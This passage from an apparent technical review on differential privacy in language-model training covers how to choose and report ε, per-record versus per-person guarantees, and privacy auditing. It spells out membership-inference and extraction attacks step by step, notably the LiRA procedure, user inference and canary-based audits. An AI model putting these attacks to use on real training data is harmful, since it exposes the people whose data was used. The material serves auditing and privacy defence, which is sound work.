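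Pathiraja and Reiter suggest choosing ε by first deciding how much disclosure risk is acceptable. An agency considers the ratio of an adversary's odds of learning Alice's diagnosis if she takes part in a dataset to his odds if she doesn't. It decides how much the published results may increase that ratio for each belief the adversary might start with, then uses the smallest ε that any of these limits requires. In their example, the agency accepts a tenfold increase for an adversary who initially thinks that participants are much less likely to have the diagnosis, but only a doubling for one who thinks participation makes no difference. Changing Alice's diagnosis replaces a record, which can have an effect of up to 2ε under the add/remove convention, so an ε of about 0.35 would guarantee that the ratio at most doubles. The method is for published statistics and assumes δ = 0, so it can't be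 applied directly to a language model, but 0.35 is far stricter than the middle tier for machine learning.

### The dispute over large budgets

Critics say that differential privacy (DP) means little when ε is large. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that the theoretical promise depends on ε being close to 0, and that nobody has defined the upper limit of a "small" ε. It quotes a warning from DP's developers that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". One of its examples is the US census, whose final production setting was ε = 18.19 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which makes e^ε about 79 million. Ponomareva and colleagues cite another critique, *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), for the phrase "DP in the name only" and for evidence that ordinary techniques against overfitting sometimes protect people about as well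 as DP with a large ε.

The census guarantee looks better under the Gaussian calculation, but it is still not strong. Gomez and colleagues computed μ = 2.702 for a budget allocation that the Census Bureau released in August 2022. At that value, an attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets could be right 91% of the time.

Cyffers (2025), one of the defenders, argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that intuitions from yes/no questions make large values of ε look worse than they are. Her example is a survey in which people report one of 3,790 emoji. Each person gives the true emoji with probability 75% and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The coin flips in the tax survey also produced a true answer 75% of the time, with an ε of about 1.1. With 3,790 options, ε is about 9.3, even though a quarter of the answers are still false.

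The odds rule explains why both numbers are right. An attacker with no idea which emoji Alice chose starts from odds of 1 to 3,789, and multiplying by e^9.3 raises them to about 3 to 1, or 75%. The example leaves out an attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji, one of which is the answer Alice gave. He can be more than 99.9% sure that her answer is the true one. A large ε can therefore protect a secret that is hard to guess but fail to protect the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether Alice was in the dataset at all.

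Measured protection also depends on what the attacker knows. Ponomareva and colleagues list experiments in which models with an ε in the hundreds or higher leaked much less training text than models without DP. In most such experiments, the attacker has to reconstruct a whole record from limited knowledge. When researchers instead gave the attacker the knowledge that the definition of DP assumes, the attacks came close to the theoretical limit. The experiments are therefore evidence that a large ε can protect against attackers like those tested, but much weaker evidence that it protects someone whose employer or relative already knows most of their data.

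Defenders also hope that better mathematics will lower the published epsilons. The usual accounting assumes that the attacker sees the noisy update from every training step, but most people see only the finished model. If the attacker does see every update, there is little room to lower the values. Gomez and colleagues consider modern accounting methods precise because the privacy loss measured in tests on specially constructed datasets nearly reaches the calculated limits. Any large reduction would require proving how much hiding the updates protects people, and nobody has a general proof for large neural networks.

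The most persuasive argument for a large ε is that the usual alternative is worse. According to Desfontaines, organisations that reject a large ε rarely keep the data to themselves. They usually fall back on methods such as k-anonymity, which have no comparable guarantee and which attackers keep breaking. Lowering ε far enough will stop an attack on a DP system, while raising k from 20 to 30 may not help at all against an attack on k-anonymity.

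This is a good reason to use DP with a large ε, but not to advertise the result as anonymous. The two camps disagree less on this point than they appear to. Cyffers accepts that if every available algorithm needs a high privacy budget, the field has not yet achieved private learning for that task, and that in that case developers should use DP without claiming full privacy.

### What has to accompany an epsilon

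Cyffers thinks the order of magnitude of ε matters more than its exact value, and what it covers matters more than either. Apple advertised a budget of 1 for its first deployment, she writes, but the system allowed 16 per person per day, so the total passed any meaningful level within days. To compare two values, a reader needs to know at least the following:

- The privacy unit. An ε for one passage says little about someone who wrote a thousand of them.
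- The value of δ, or better, μ or the full curve.
- The neighbour definition: add/remove or replace-one.
- How the trainer drew the batches, and whether the accountant assumed the same method. If it did not, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend also reporting an ε that takes no credit for sampling.
- The type of accountant. For a million examples, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they report an ε of 1.2 from a Rényi accountant and 0.59 from a PLD accountant after one pass through the data. After 100 passes the two nearly agree, at 4.95 and 4.62.
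- Whether the budget includes tuning runs. If a developer trains 20 models on the same private data at ε = 2 and keeps the best, plain addition gives a total of 40, although more careful accounting can lower it.
- Which stages of training the guarantee covers. Many developers fine-tune with DP after ordinary pretraining on public data. If some of the private records also appear in the public data, the ε for fine-tuning doesn't account for that exposure.
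- Whom the guarantee protects against. With the same noise on each person's contribution, a local ε of 100 for each of 10,000 people becomes a central ε of roughly 1, because the central figure assumes a trustworthy server.

Published lists of deployments often leave out much of this. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) note in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that Desfontaines' list, the best known, focuses on privacy parameters and omits several facts crucial to understanding a deployment. Engineers still use such lists as benchmarks when designing new systems, according to Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. An ε can therefore become normal because others have used it, regardless of what it protected in their deployments. Altman and colleagues propose a public registry, hosted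 by NIST, that would describe each deployment in a common format. A version run by OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, had more than 30 entries in December 2025. The group was still revising the NIST proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

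## Whose data is protected: one record, one document or one person?

VaultGemma's guarantee, ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Alice gets its full protection only if everything she contributed fits into one sequence. If she has posted on forums for ten years, her writing is spread over many sequences, and the guarantee protects her much less.

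According to the technical report on *VaultGemma*, the trainers made these sequences by cutting up long documents and packing short ones together, so a sequence can hold part of one document or several whole ones. They also weighted their source datasets by quality, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Under the guarantee, each repeated sequence counts as a separate privacy unit. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so seven copies would count as about 70 units.

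According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact about Alice occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers about it will be much the same as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. Google considered the sequence a natural unit for its training mixture of web pages, code and articles, but recommends user-level DP where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

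Other projects use other units:

- An example is one training record, such as a document, a paragraph or a prompt. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects one prompt at a time.
- A device is the natural unit when training takes place on phones. Someone with a phone and a tablet then counts as two units, and a family that shares a tablet counts as one.
- Some guarantees cover a device for a limited period. *Mayfly* (2024), a Google system that computes statistics from data on phones, guarantees ε = 2 per device per week. By plain addition, a phone that takes part every week has a budget of 104 for the year.
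- A user-level unit is everything that one person contributed.
- A unit can also be a whole organisation, such as a hospital that wants all its patients protected as a group.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends user-level or larger units wherever possible. In its example of a bank's chat assistant, a customer may mention the same account number in many conversations, and a guarantee for each conversation may not stop the model from memorizing it. But a dataset contains fewer units when each one is larger, and fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. Few datasets cover that many hospitals, for example, though a popular app has that many users.

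### How the guarantee weakens with each extra record

A guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for several, a property called group privacy. Suppose Alice wrote k of the records in a dataset D₀. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets D₁, D₂ and so on, up to Dₖ, which contains nothing of hers. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so the DP inequality applies at every link. After two links it gives

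Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

After k links, the budget for Alice's records together is

ε′ = kε,  δ′ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If a developer trains on private messages with an example-level ε of 2 and Alice wrote 50 of them, her formal bound is ε = 100. Because e^100 is about 3 × 10⁴³, that bound would allow an attacker to go from a one-in-a-trillion suspicion to near certainty. δ grows even faster than ε, rising exponentially with the number of messages. With VaultGemma's δ as the starting value, the formula gives a δ above 1 once Alice has 13 messages. Any procedure then satisfies the inequality, including one that publishes her messages in full.

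With a bound of 100, the guarantee no longer rules out that the model leaks Alice's messages, though it may not leak them. The formula also gives a looser bound than necessary for DP-SGD, because it holds for any DP procedure and doesn't take into account how DP-SGD works.

Example-level DP also protects people unequally. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) counted the training records per sender in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 and the most prolific had 5,049. By the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of records, an example-level ε of 1 becomes 2 for the median sender and 5,049 for the most prolific.

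### Two ways to protect everything a person wrote

A developer who holds all the data in a data centre can adapt DP-SGD to whole people in two ways.

With example-level sampling, the developer keeps at most k records from each person, pools them and runs ordinary DP-SGD on the pool. The algorithm still samples and clips individual records, but the developer adds enough noise to hide any k of them together.

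With user-level sampling, the algorithm draws people instead of records. For each person drawn, it averages the gradients of several of their records and clips the average to length C. Alice can then change the sum by at most C, no matter how much she wrote. The privacy accounting is the same as before, with people in place of records.

Example-level sampling used to look impractical because developers calculated its noise from the general group-privacy formula. To get an acceptable δ, they had to start from an exponentially smaller one, which raised ε. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives a much better bound by accounting for how many of Alice's records land in the same batch. Suppose she has ten records and each has a 1% chance of being drawn. In about 90% of steps the batch contains none of them, and the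 chance that it contains all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. The new privacy accountant therefore compares a bell curve centred on 0 with a mixture of bell curves centred on 0, 1, 2 and so on, each weighted by the probability of drawing that many of her records.

In an example from Charles and colleagues with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, their bound on ε grows almost linearly with the number of records per person. Under the older calculation, ε grows exponentially, and at the two lower noise levels tested it has no finite value for larger groups of records. They also proved that their bound is exact in the worst case, so better accounting cannot improve the guarantee for example-level sampling without extra assumptions.

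Which method needs less noise depends on how varied each person's records are. If the gradients from Alice's records all point in the same direction, their average is as long as any one of them, and averaging has no benefit. If the gradients from 16 records point in unrelated directions, their average is about a quarter as long. The developer can then set a lower clipping limit, which reduces the noise in proportion.

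### How many records to keep from each person

The contribution bound limits how many records each person can supply. In example-level sampling, a high bound means the developer must add enough noise to protect the heaviest contributors, even if most people wrote very little. A low bound needs less noise but discards data. Developers can't just try many bounds and keep the best, because each trial takes a lot of compute and uses some of the privacy budget.

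To find a rule for setting the bound on examples per user, Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on two public datasets. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, supplied about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News supplied about 708,000 news articles from 8,759 web domains, with each domain treated as a user. The best bounds were about 128 examples per user for Stack Overflow and 16 for CC-News, almost exactly the median number per user in each dataset. Similar bounds worked across different values of ε and amounts of computing. The averages are much higher, about 400 and 80, because a minority of users contributed most of the data. Limiting each user to the median therefore discards most of the examples in both datasets. The median is computed from private data, but a developer can estimate it with DP.

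With user-level sampling, a developer with a fixed amount of computing can either include more people in each batch or take more records from each person. On the Stack Overflow dataset at ε = 4, it was best to take one record per person until the batch had 512 people, and only then to take more from each. Earlier federated experiments on the same dataset had used 1,000 people per batch with 256 records each. In a data centre, 4,096 people with 64 records each gave a better model for about the same amount of computing.

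### Which method gave better models

User-level sampling usually performed better than example-level sampling. On Stack Overflow it did at least as well in every setting that Charles and colleagues tried, and its advantage was largest with a small ε and a large compute budget. On CC-News it did better in many settings but not all. Even under user-level DP, fine-tuning on the private data with either method gave better results than no fine-tuning.

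Charles and colleagues report that user-level sampling did especially well on CC-News at small ε. But *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a blog post about a later version of the study, reports that example-level sampling was better on CC-News for stronger privacy or with little computing power. Both accounts favour user-level sampling when computing power is plentiful.

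The ε values in the 2024 paper are useful for comparing the methods, but they are not guarantees for the people in the datasets. The experiments used shuffled batches, while the accounting assumed random draws. The paper says developers should not report guarantees on sensitive data this way. For CC-News, the accounting also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset had.

Chua and colleagues independently compared the same two approaches on a smaller scale, using a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They measured perplexity, where lower values mean better text prediction. On the Enron emails at ε = 8, perplexity was 28.3 with user-level sampling and 28.5 with example-level sampling. At ε = 1, the figures were 33.4 and 33.5. Without noise or a privacy guarantee, perplexity was about 19, so the choice of method affected perplexity far less than protecting whole senders did.

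The best contribution bound in their experiments also depended on ε. With randomly chosen emails and example-level sampling, keeping five emails per sender worked best at ε = 1, and keeping ten worked best at ε = 8, where the extra noise did less harm. Choosing each sender's longest emails gave slightly better models than choosing at random.

### Messages that belong to several people

Chua and colleagues assigned each email to its sender, which leaves a gap. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's, Bob's user-level guarantee does not cover it, even though it contains private information about him.

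Ganesh and colleagues instead assign each email to its sender and every recipient. Their guarantee, which they call fixed-graph DP, compares the real dataset with one in which the text of every email one person sent or received could be completely different. The record of who wrote to whom is the same in both datasets, so the guarantee does not formally cover it. A stronger definition would remove the person and all their emails from the dataset, but nobody knows how to train even modestly sized models under that definition. Ganesh and colleagues think it quite unlikely that an attacker could exploit the difference between the two definitions on realistic data, though they leave the question open.

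Shared ownership makes it much harder to limit each person's contribution. When every record has one owner, the developer can pick k records from each person separately. An email to ten people, however, counts toward the limits of the sender and all ten recipients. Finding the largest set of emails that keeps everyone within the limit is NP-hard even if each person is allowed only one email, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. User-level sampling does not avoid the problem, because clipping Alice's average gradient does not limit what her emails contribute through Bob's average gradient.

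Ganesh and colleagues sort the records by number of owners, fewest first, and accept each one unless it would put somebody over the per-person limit. They tested this method on 1.9 million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, counting each paper's authors as its owners. With a limit of two abstracts per author, it kept 370,019, or about a fifth of the dataset. An exact solver found a set only slightly larger, at 374,663, so the loss comes from the limit itself.

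The method also favours papers with few authors. A model trained on the selected abstracts did noticeably worse than one trained on the same number of random abstracts with the same noise, a difference comparable to dividing ε by about 1.4 or more. For private chats, the same rule would drop large group conversations first, leaving little training data on how people talk in groups.

Processing records one after another is also too slow for very large collections of shared documents or group photos. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that handles many users in parallel. In each round, the algorithm nominates records for every user up to that user's remaining allowance, and accepts only the records nominated for all their owners. By default it ranks the records in the same random order for every user, which makes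 it more likely that a record is nominated for all its owners. The developer still has to identify the owners first. Email headers list them, but for a group photo the developer would have to recognise the faces.

Listing senders and recipients doesn't cover everyone whose secrets are in the text. Several relatives may discuss Carol's illness in messages she never receives. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that group privacy still gives her some protection if the information occurs in only a few people's data. With a user-level ε of 1 and five relatives, the bound on ε for those messages is about 5.

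### Accounts are not people

A user-level guarantee usually applies to an account. Protecting each person would require every record to be perfectly labeled with everyone it concerns, and Ponomareva and colleagues say such labels are essentially never available. If Alice has two accounts, each with an ε of 1, her bound is about 2. If she and her partner share an account, the guarantee covers their combined data as one unit.

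Mistakes of this size are tolerable if ε starts small, but the same doubling can also raise ε from 8 to 16. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest testing what leaks about people who contributed more data than the guarantee assumes, for example by planting ten records from one artificial person when the guarantee covers only one record per username. Some training methods also let a developer state two guarantees for the same model, a stronger one for each example and a weaker one for each user.

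## Can an attacker still tell who was in the training data?

A stated ε limits what any attacker could learn, including through attacks not yet invented. To see what attackers can learn today, researchers attack trained models, usually with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This is a natural test of DP because the definition compares training with a record to training without it. Membership can also be sensitive itself, for example if everyone in the training data has the same disease.

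### From a score to a decision

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a record. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a low loss suggests that the record was in the training data. But a routine phrase like "please find attached" has a low loss under any language model, and an odd sentence can have a high loss even after training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes this attack's high false-positive rate to such differences in how predictable text is.

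Stronger attacks correct for difficulty with reference models. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of similar data. About half of them will have seen any given record.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the record. This gives two ranges of typical losses, one for models that trained on the record and one for models that did not.
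3. Compute the target model's loss on the record, and divide its probability under the first range by its probability under the second.
4. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, decide that the record was in the training data.

The attack takes a lot of compute because training each reference model takes about as much as training the target. A lighter version uses a single reference model, often the public model that the developer fine-tuned. If the fine-tuned model predicts a record much better than the public one, the record was probably in the fine-tuning data. Other attacks need no reference model. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the loss with how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text, and another that uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

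### Why an average can hide the people at risk

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 non-members, it catches about 1.1% of members, 11 times as many as guessing would. Now suppose a second attack gives a weak hint about everyone, with an AUC of 0.70 and scores for members and non-members that follow bell curves of equal width. It catches only about 0.9% of members at the same false-positive rate. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which the DP inequality limits.

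False positives also matter because most people an attacker might test were not in the data. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If half of the people tested are members, 91% of those flagged are members, but if only 1 in 100 is a member, that share falls to 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's flags become much less reliable when members are rare and the target model does not overfit, although its scores still rank records usefully.

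Averaging over all records can also make a weak defence look strong. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) argue that a defence should protect the most vulnerable records against the strongest attack. In image datasets, the most vulnerable records tend to be mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical pictures. One record is too few to estimate an attack's error rate, so the researchers plant many canaries, which are test records about as exposed as the worst real record. Mislabelled pictures usually work well as canaries, but not against a defence that ignores labels, so the canaries have to suit the defence. The researchers studied five defences without a formal guarantee and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD, even when DP-SGD used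 an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

*TRAP* cites a 2026 audit that found the same problem in medical imaging models. The attack barely beat chance on average but was almost perfect for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

### Attacks on models trained without DP

Single records from very large pretraining datasets are hard to identify. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, and used 128 of them to attack each target model. When the target had been trained for one pass over its data, as is common in pretraining, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, where 0.5 is chance, with no steady trend as models grew.

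The attack was often wrong even about the records it scored highest. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members of the training data, against 500 expected from guessing. If only 1 in 100 candidates had been a member, about 2% of the records flagged on equally strong evidence would have been members.

Repeated training on the same records makes the attack stronger. With total training held fixed, passing twice through half the data instead of once through all of it raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 to 0.744. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Records that the model saw late in training were more vulnerable to the attack than early ones, and the most vulnerable records tended to be long. The compute needed for reference models makes it difficult to repeat these experiments on the largest models in use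 today.

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large pretrained models, but Hayes and colleagues explain why those results are unreliable. The studies used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can separate the two by their references to recent events, even if the model has memorized nothing. Differences in topic or source cause the same error. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that tests that don't use the model at all could outperform published attacks on such datasets. A valid experiment splits one pool of records at random before training, as Hayes and colleagues did. In such experiments, many attacks that need little compute barely beat guessing.

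Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack, because fine-tuning datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on six datasets. An attack that used the public Pythia model as its only reference reached an average AUC of 0.97 on data resembling Pythia's pretraining text and 0.88 on other data.

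Publishing only text generated by a fine-tuned model gives some protection against membership inference but does not stop it. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on Enron emails, with canaries repeated ten times each, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then trained a second model on the new emails and attacked it. The attack still worked, though less well than on the original model, because traces of the canaries were spread thinly across the generated text.

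A person with many records is easier to detect than any one of those records. In user inference, the attacker has some of Alice's writing and wants to know whether a developer trained on anything she wrote. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2024) showed that the attacker's samples only have to resemble what Alice contributed and need not come from the training data. The attack compares how well the fine-tuned model and a reference model predict each sample, then averages the results. It was almost perfect on some fine-tuning datasets, and it worked best on people with an unusual style or a large share of the data.

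Averaging scores across a person's texts helps an attacker because weak clues add up while random errors partly cancel. If one text gives an AUC of 0.60, then 50 texts with independent errors would give about 0.96, assuming bell-shaped scores. The real gain is smaller because clues from one person's texts are not fully independent. Still, a low AUC for single messages does not mean an attacker would fail to identify someone who wrote hundreds of them.

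### What remains after private training

Researchers in three recent studies attacked language models fine-tuned with and without DP. Marek and colleagues used DP to protect passages of 256 tokens. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset between 1 and 50 times each. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains tested a code-completion model on its internal code.

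| Study | Model and private data | AUC without DP | AUC with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, planted contact details | 0.631 | 0.453 at ε = 5 |
| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, planted contact details | 0.738 | 0.497 at ε = 5 |
| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, text similar to its pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 at ε = 8; 0.51 at ε = 0.1 |
| Marek and colleagues | Pythia 1B, chat dialogues and German Wikipedia | 0.88 | 0.51 at ε = 8; 0.51 at ε = 0.1 |
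| Grigorenko and colleagues | Mellum 4B, internal Kotlin code | 0.901 | 0.606 at ε ≈ 30 |

The Pythia figures are averages over four fine-tuning methods, for the attack that uses the public model as its reference. All the figures in the table are AUCs, so a few records could still have been exposed.

DP greatly weakened the attacks in every row, even at values of ε that guarantee little. In Noor and colleagues' canary test, the ε of 5 covers a single training example. For a phone number that appears 50 times, group privacy gives a bound of 250, which is no formal protection, yet the attack did about as well as guessing. The same was true at ε = 3 and ε = 8, so these tests could not show that the smaller ε protects people better.

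Some of this protection came from models that had learned little from their data and so had little to leak. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma with DP, it scored 32% on a task with three possible answers, no better than guessing. Gemma 2 is a better test because its accuracy on that task fell only from 87% to 74%, while the attack on it dropped to chance. Llama's AUC of 0.453 is below chance, so the planted canaries tended to score lower than the unplanted ones. An attacker could reverse the scores to get an AUC of 0.547. The AUC hardly changed between training runs, so it probably reflects a slight difference between the two groups.

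The JetBrains comparison also does not isolate the effect of DP, because the non-private model trained on 8 million examples and the private one on 80,000. Grigorenko and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.606 as close to a random guess, but it is about as high as some AUCs that Hayes and colleagues found without DP.

Marek and colleagues also tried an attack whose reference model they had fine-tuned on another part of the private dataset. Its AUC reached 0.80 at ε = 0.1, higher than a correct guarantee allows. With δ near zero, the AUC can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1. Even if the attack compares datasets in which one record replaces another, which can double ε, the limit is only 0.55. Either the training did not satisfy its stated ε, or something other than membership separated the two groups of records. The second is more likely, because the attack with the public reference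 model reached only 0.52 for the same dataset and fine-tuning method. The study recommends an ε below 0.1 for practical protection, partly on the basis of these implausible results.

Its finding about similar data is more credible because the same pattern appears in the simpler attack. At ε = 8, text that resembled the pretraining data leaked slightly more than unfamiliar text. Text the model had already seen in pretraining leaked about as much as new text of the same kind.

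### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Auditors use membership inference to check a claimed ε. They plant canaries in the training data, attack the model, and calculate the smallest ε that could have allowed the attack to do so well. The calculation reverses the limit on true positives:

ε ≥ ln( (true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate )

If the attack catches 40% of planted canaries and wrongly flags 2% of unplanted ones, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The auditor then lowers this figure to allow for chance. If the result is still above the claimed ε, the claim is false. If it is below, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been too weak to disprove it.

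Classic audits train the model hundreds or thousands of times, half of them with a particular canary and half without, which takes too much compute for large models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a way to audit with a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones. Under ε-DP with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the auditor learns whether earlier guesses were right.

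Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 180 right. At ε = 1, the auditor could expect to get at most 73% right, or about 146 guesses, so 180 is practically impossible. The result rules out any ε below about 1.8 with 95% confidence. The number of guesses limits what an audit can prove. Even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 would show only that ε is at least 5.8, which could not refute a claim of ε = 8.

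A later one-run method by Mahloujifar and colleagues compares the guesses with the whole curve of possible error rates instead of a single ε. Boglioni and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* that this method consistently gives higher lower bounds than the original. They also optimised canaries for image classifiers to make them easier to detect, which raised the bounds to several times those of earlier work. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of what the model retains about any canary.

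Audits of language models have needed specially designed canaries. Panda and colleagues (2025) built canaries from tokens that do not otherwise occur in the data, and obtained a lower bound on ε of about 1 for a model with a stated ε of 4. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) used such canaries on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the Enron emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The measured lower bound was mostly above 1 when training changed all the parameters, but not always above 1 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

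Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write unusual but fairly natural emails, called canaries, by making it choose unlikely words more often than normal. They planted 3,000 canaries in the training data and kept another 3,000 out. Each canary's score was its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the original model. Auditors can make such canaries without looking at private data, and can repeat them to test secrets that occur several times. The main experiments used ten copies of each planted canary, which together replaced 6.4% of the training emails. A company auditing a model it plans to release would want to replace fewer emails.

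Auditors can also test whether the model outputs a planted secret, but the secret has to be hard to guess. Che and colleagues prove that if it is easy to guess, a successful extraction can be consistent with the claimed ε.

### Why measured leakage is so far below the limit

Weak attacks explain part of the gap. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model with a noise multiplier of 1/256, which is so little noise that the proven guarantee was a μ of about 13,000. Most kinds of canary still gave a measured μ below 1.35. At that level, an attacker can catch 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members, the same odds as in the coin-flip survey about taxes. Only the new canaries exceeded it, so an auditor using any of the older ones would have missed the problem.

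The proven figure was pessimistic because it was based on a canary taking part in every training step. Assuming a more realistic five steps gives a μ of about 572. The audit could not have confirmed even that value, because its highest possible reading with 3,000 canaries in each group is 7.17.

The rest of the gap depends on what the attacker sees. The proven limit allows for an attacker who observes every noisy update, but the attacks in the table used only a finished model and fairly ordinary text. That difference may protect people, or a better attack may recover much of the lost information. Boglioni and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since better canaries alone increased the measured leakage severalfold.

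### When the stated guarantee is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the training program did what its documentation describes. Sometimes a bug makes the stated ε false.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues audited the public code for a new private training method that had reported an ε of 0.21 for a classifier of handwritten digits. The code had added too little noise, and ε was in fact at least 2.79. They showed this by training the classifier many thousands of times with and without one planted image. The chance that the audit was wrong was less than one in a billion.

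Privacy accounting can be wrong even if the code adds the intended noise. Chua and colleagues showed that this can happen when developers shuffle their data but use accounting that assumes Poisson sampling. The first DP-FTRL results also had an accounting error.

Reported privacy budgets also often omit tuning runs. At JetBrains, Grigorenko and colleagues searched over five LoRA sizes and four privacy budgets, the largest of them 1,000, before choosing the model with ε ≈ 30, a figure that covers only the chosen run. Adding up the budgets of all 20 combinations would give 5,670. That sum greatly overstates what the choice of settings could reveal about one record, but the true total is still higher than 30. JetBrains used the model only for research and did not deploy it.

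An audit is good at catching gross errors like the one in the digit classifier, but much less likely to catch an accounting error that doubles ε. An attack that measures 1 when the true ε is 4 may still measure less than 4 when the true ε is 8. To find such errors, someone has to inspect the code, the sampling method and the record of tuning runs. Outsiders can rarely do that, although some newer systems use hardware that lets them check which program is running.

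## Does it stop a model from repeating its training data?

Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data. Extraction is usually more harmful, because the attacker gets the text itself, such as a phone number or a password. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured this risk by planting a canary such as "The random number is 281265017" in the training text of a small language model. They compared the probability that the trained model gave this number with the probabilities it gave the other nine-digit numbers, and defined

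exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

If the planted number ranks first out of a billion, its exposure is about 30. If the model has retained nothing about the number, it will on average rank about halfway down the list. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) translates that rank into an exposure of about 1.

Without DP, the canary had an estimated exposure of 31, and Carlini and colleagues could extract it. (Their estimate extrapolates from a sample of numbers, so it can slightly exceed the maximum.) Standard techniques against overfitting didn't help. With DP-SGD at six values of ε from 0.65 to one billion, exposure stayed between 1.1 and 3.2, too low for extraction. Exposure was only 2.8 even at an ε of one billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. A number the model had never seen would reach that exposure about one time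 in seven. Clipping and a little noise were apparently enough to hide a single unusual sentence. But the model had only about 600,000 parameters, and the experiment did not test a secret that many records share.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

The technical report on *VaultGemma* describes a much larger test. The model's developers took about a million samples spread evenly across the training data's sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Xiong and colleagues call text that a model completes exactly in this way "discoverably memorized". The developers also counted near matches, in which the continuation was within a 10% edit distance of the original.

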